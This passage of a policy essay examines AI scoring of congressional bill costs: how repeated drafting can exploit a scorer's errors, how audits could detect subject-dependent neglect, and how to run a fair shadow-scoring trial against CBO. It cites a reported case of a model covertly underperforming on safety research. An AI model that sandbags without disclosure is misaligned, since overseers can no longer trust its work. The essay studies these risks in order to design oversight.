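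Suppose a committee has many versions of a bill, and each would really cost $100 billion. The AI scorer has no bias, but its estimate for each version is typically wrong by $10 billion, and the errors are unrelated. The committee chooses the version with the lowest estimate.

| Versions tried | Average estimate for the chosen version | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
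| 10 | $85 billion | $100 billion |
| 100 | $75 billion | $100 billion |
| 1,000 | $68 billion | $100 billion |
| 10,000 | $61 billion | $100 billion |

In this example, the search finds the scorer's mistakes even if nobody cheats or knows which estimates are wrong. In reality the errors would be related, because versions that differ by a few words share most of their assumptions, so random changes would gain less. But drafters with an AI of their own could look for the kinds of wording that the scorer handles badly instead of searching at random.

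A separate estimate of the final text would correct much of this error. If the second estimator's errors are unrelated to the first's, its estimate for the bill chosen from 1,000 versions will average $100 billion, the real cost. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, as they might with two AI systems trained on much the same text, the second estimate will average $74 billion. The final check should therefore come from people, or at least from a model with different data and methods.

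Congress could also limit the number of queries per bill. Rounding preliminary answers to the nearest $20 billion would give drafters less to exploit, but it would also make the answers less useful to honest drafters. The final score could be published with the number of versions the drafters tried, so that opponents would know to be more suspicious of a low score from the 900th version than of one from the third. Publishing only the number would let drafters keep the abandoned versions private.

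### Effort that varies with the subject

An AI system might work less carefully on some subjects than on others without showing it. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Neglect would be hard to notice in scoring because a careless estimate looks much like a careful one, though OpenAI's finding is not evidence that any model would neglect a tax bill. If an AI skipped the research on how taxpayers react, it might score the invented bill at $300 billion instead of $234 billion. Both figures are plausible, and outcomes would probably not expose the error either.

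Human analysts also have subjects that bore or annoy them. But each analyst covers one area, and colleagues who know her work review it, so her neglect affects a limited number of bills. If Congress relied on one AI model, the same weakness could affect every bill on a subject, in every office that used the model.

Auditors could test whether a bill's subject biases an AI's score by using pairs of invented bills that differ only in subject. One might create a tax credit for heat pumps and the other a tax credit for gas boilers, with identical prices, sales and data on how buyers respond. The correct scores are the same, so a consistent gap would reveal a fault. The auditors should also compare how the AI reached each score, for example by counting the studies it consulted and checking whether it tested its assumptions.

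Auditors would need many pairs of tasks to detect that an AI performs better on one subject than on another. If it does 80 per cent of its tasks properly on one subject and 70 per cent on the other, they would need about 290 tasks on each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They would also miss any differences they had not thought to look for.

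### How to run a fair shadow-scoring trial

In shadow scoring, an AI would score the same bills as the official scorekeeper so that legislators could compare the results, but the AI's scores would have no legal force. A trial on bills that CBO has already scored would be the easiest to organise but nearly worthless, because CBO's estimates are public and a language model's training data probably includes many of them. A model asked for the cost of the 2017 tax law may repeat the official figure of $1,456 billion instead of estimating it.

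CBO's own paperwork offers a way round this. Every quarter it lists the committee-approved bills that it has not yet scored, as CBO did for those waiting at the end of March 2026. A model cannot have memorised a score that does not exist. A trial could use the list in this way:

1. On the day the list comes out, the organisers take every bill on it, so that nobody can choose the easy ones.
2. They fix the AI's version, settings, instructions and tools, and give it the text of each bill, CBO's baseline and whatever public data it asks for.
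3. The AI estimates all the bills within a few days. The organisers lodge the results with an outside body and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters a figure.
4. CBO's analysts finish their own estimates without seeing the AI's.
5. When CBO publishes a score, the organisers release the AI's estimate for that bill.

The AI could still have access to some official figures. The March list includes House bills that a Senate committee had approved, such as the ACRES Act on reducing wildfire risk, and CBO may have scored an earlier version of such a bill for the House. Other bills closely resemble proposals from previous Congresses. The organisers should report results separately for bills with no earlier official estimate and trust those results most. They should also record everything the AI looks up, in case a preliminary CBO figure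 has reached the press.

AI could also influence the official estimate, because CBO's staff use commercial AI platforms in their work. The official and shadow estimates might therefore share a mistake. CBO would need to record where AI had contributed to an estimate.

The trial should start early in a two-year Congress, because bills that have not passed die when the Congress ends. It should also run for as long as possible. CBO can finish a simple estimate within two weeks, but Bureaucracy Times found five bills that were on the waiting list in March, June and September. If the organisers stopped after three months, they would test the AI mostly on easy bills.

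They also need something to compare the AI with. If 70 of 100 bills have a negligible cost, labelling every bill "negligible" will match CBO 70 per cent of the time, and an AI that matches it 75 per cent of the time has added little. For another comparison, CBO could ask a second analyst to score 30 of the bills without seeing the first analyst's work. If the two analysts typically differ by 20 per cent, an AI that differs from CBO by 20 per cent is doing about as well as a second analyst would.

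An AI score can agree with CBO's and still be wrong, and later events will seldom settle which scores were right. In 2022 CBO estimated that extra money for tax enforcement would bring in $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal 2024. Representative Andrew Clyde pointed out that the Biden administration had reported only $1.3 billion, 18 per cent of the estimate. CBO replied that the $1.3 billion came from particular initiatives and that the IRS had not tracked everything the money produced. CBO had already lowered its projections, partly because the IRS was slow to hire and train auditors. Without better records, nobody can say how wrong the original estimate was, or whether an AI would have come closer.

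A panel of outside experts could therefore examine the largest disagreements. They would see both estimates and the reasoning behind them, rewritten in the same format, without knowing which came from the AI. Their verdict would be an opinion, but it would not depend on who had produced the estimate. The organisers should also publish the AI's mean error and mean absolute error relative to CBO, separately for each party's bills, to reveal any partisan lean.

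A trial based on this list would provide little evidence about tax estimates, because the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) produces most of them and keeps many confidential. Testing those estimates would require JCT to agree to a separate trial. The list also contains few large bills. A quarter's list might include 300 small measures and only one or two that could change the deficit noticeably, so an AI could match CBO on nearly everything and still be untested on the kind of bill that parties fight over. Collecting 20 such bills might take several Congresses, and by then the organisers would have replaced the AI many times.
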